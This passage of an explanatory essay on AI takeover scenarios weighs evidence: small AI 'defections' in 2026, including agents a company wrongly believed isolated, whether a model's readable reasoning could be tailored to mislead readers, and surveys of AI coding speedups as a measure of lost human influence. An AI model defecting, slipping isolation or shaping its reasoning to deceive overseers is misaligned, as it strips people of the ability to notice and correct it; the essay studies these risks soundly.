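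Seeing how a model behaves when defection could actually succeed would distinguish the scenarios much better, but nobody can safely run that experiment. The next best evidence is probably the model's reasoning, as long as it thinks in words people can read and hasn't learned to tailor them to readers.

Small defections are more informative about people. Those in 2026 showed that a company could wrongly believe its agents were isolated, and that a company will pause training after an embarrassing failure. These findings matter to every scenario, because each must account for how quickly people notice trouble and what they are willing to give up.

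### Has anyone measured a loss of human influence?

Kulveit and colleagues proposed many measures, such as labour's share of output and how many major company decisions are made mostly by AI. In 2026, forecasters most closely watched figures on something narrower, the speed of work inside AI companies.

In a September 2025 Anthropic survey, staff who used AI heavily typically said it made their coding 1.25 times as fast. By April 2026, the average answer from surveyed staff was 4 times. The two surveys covered different kinds of groups, and the AI Futures Project, which uses both figures, thinks employees probably overestimate the effect. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks is too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part.

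A large speedup could mean that engineers are getting more of what they want done, or that they are approving work they no longer follow. The speedup alone can't show whether people are losing influence.

The forecasters' milestones come closer, although they are predictions, not measurements. Two of them, the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher, mark the point at which a company would rather give up its people than its AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions look after people partly because they need them. If Lifland and colleagues are right, at least one company could stop needing its own researchers in 2027. Those researchers are also best placed to see a warning and refuse to continue.
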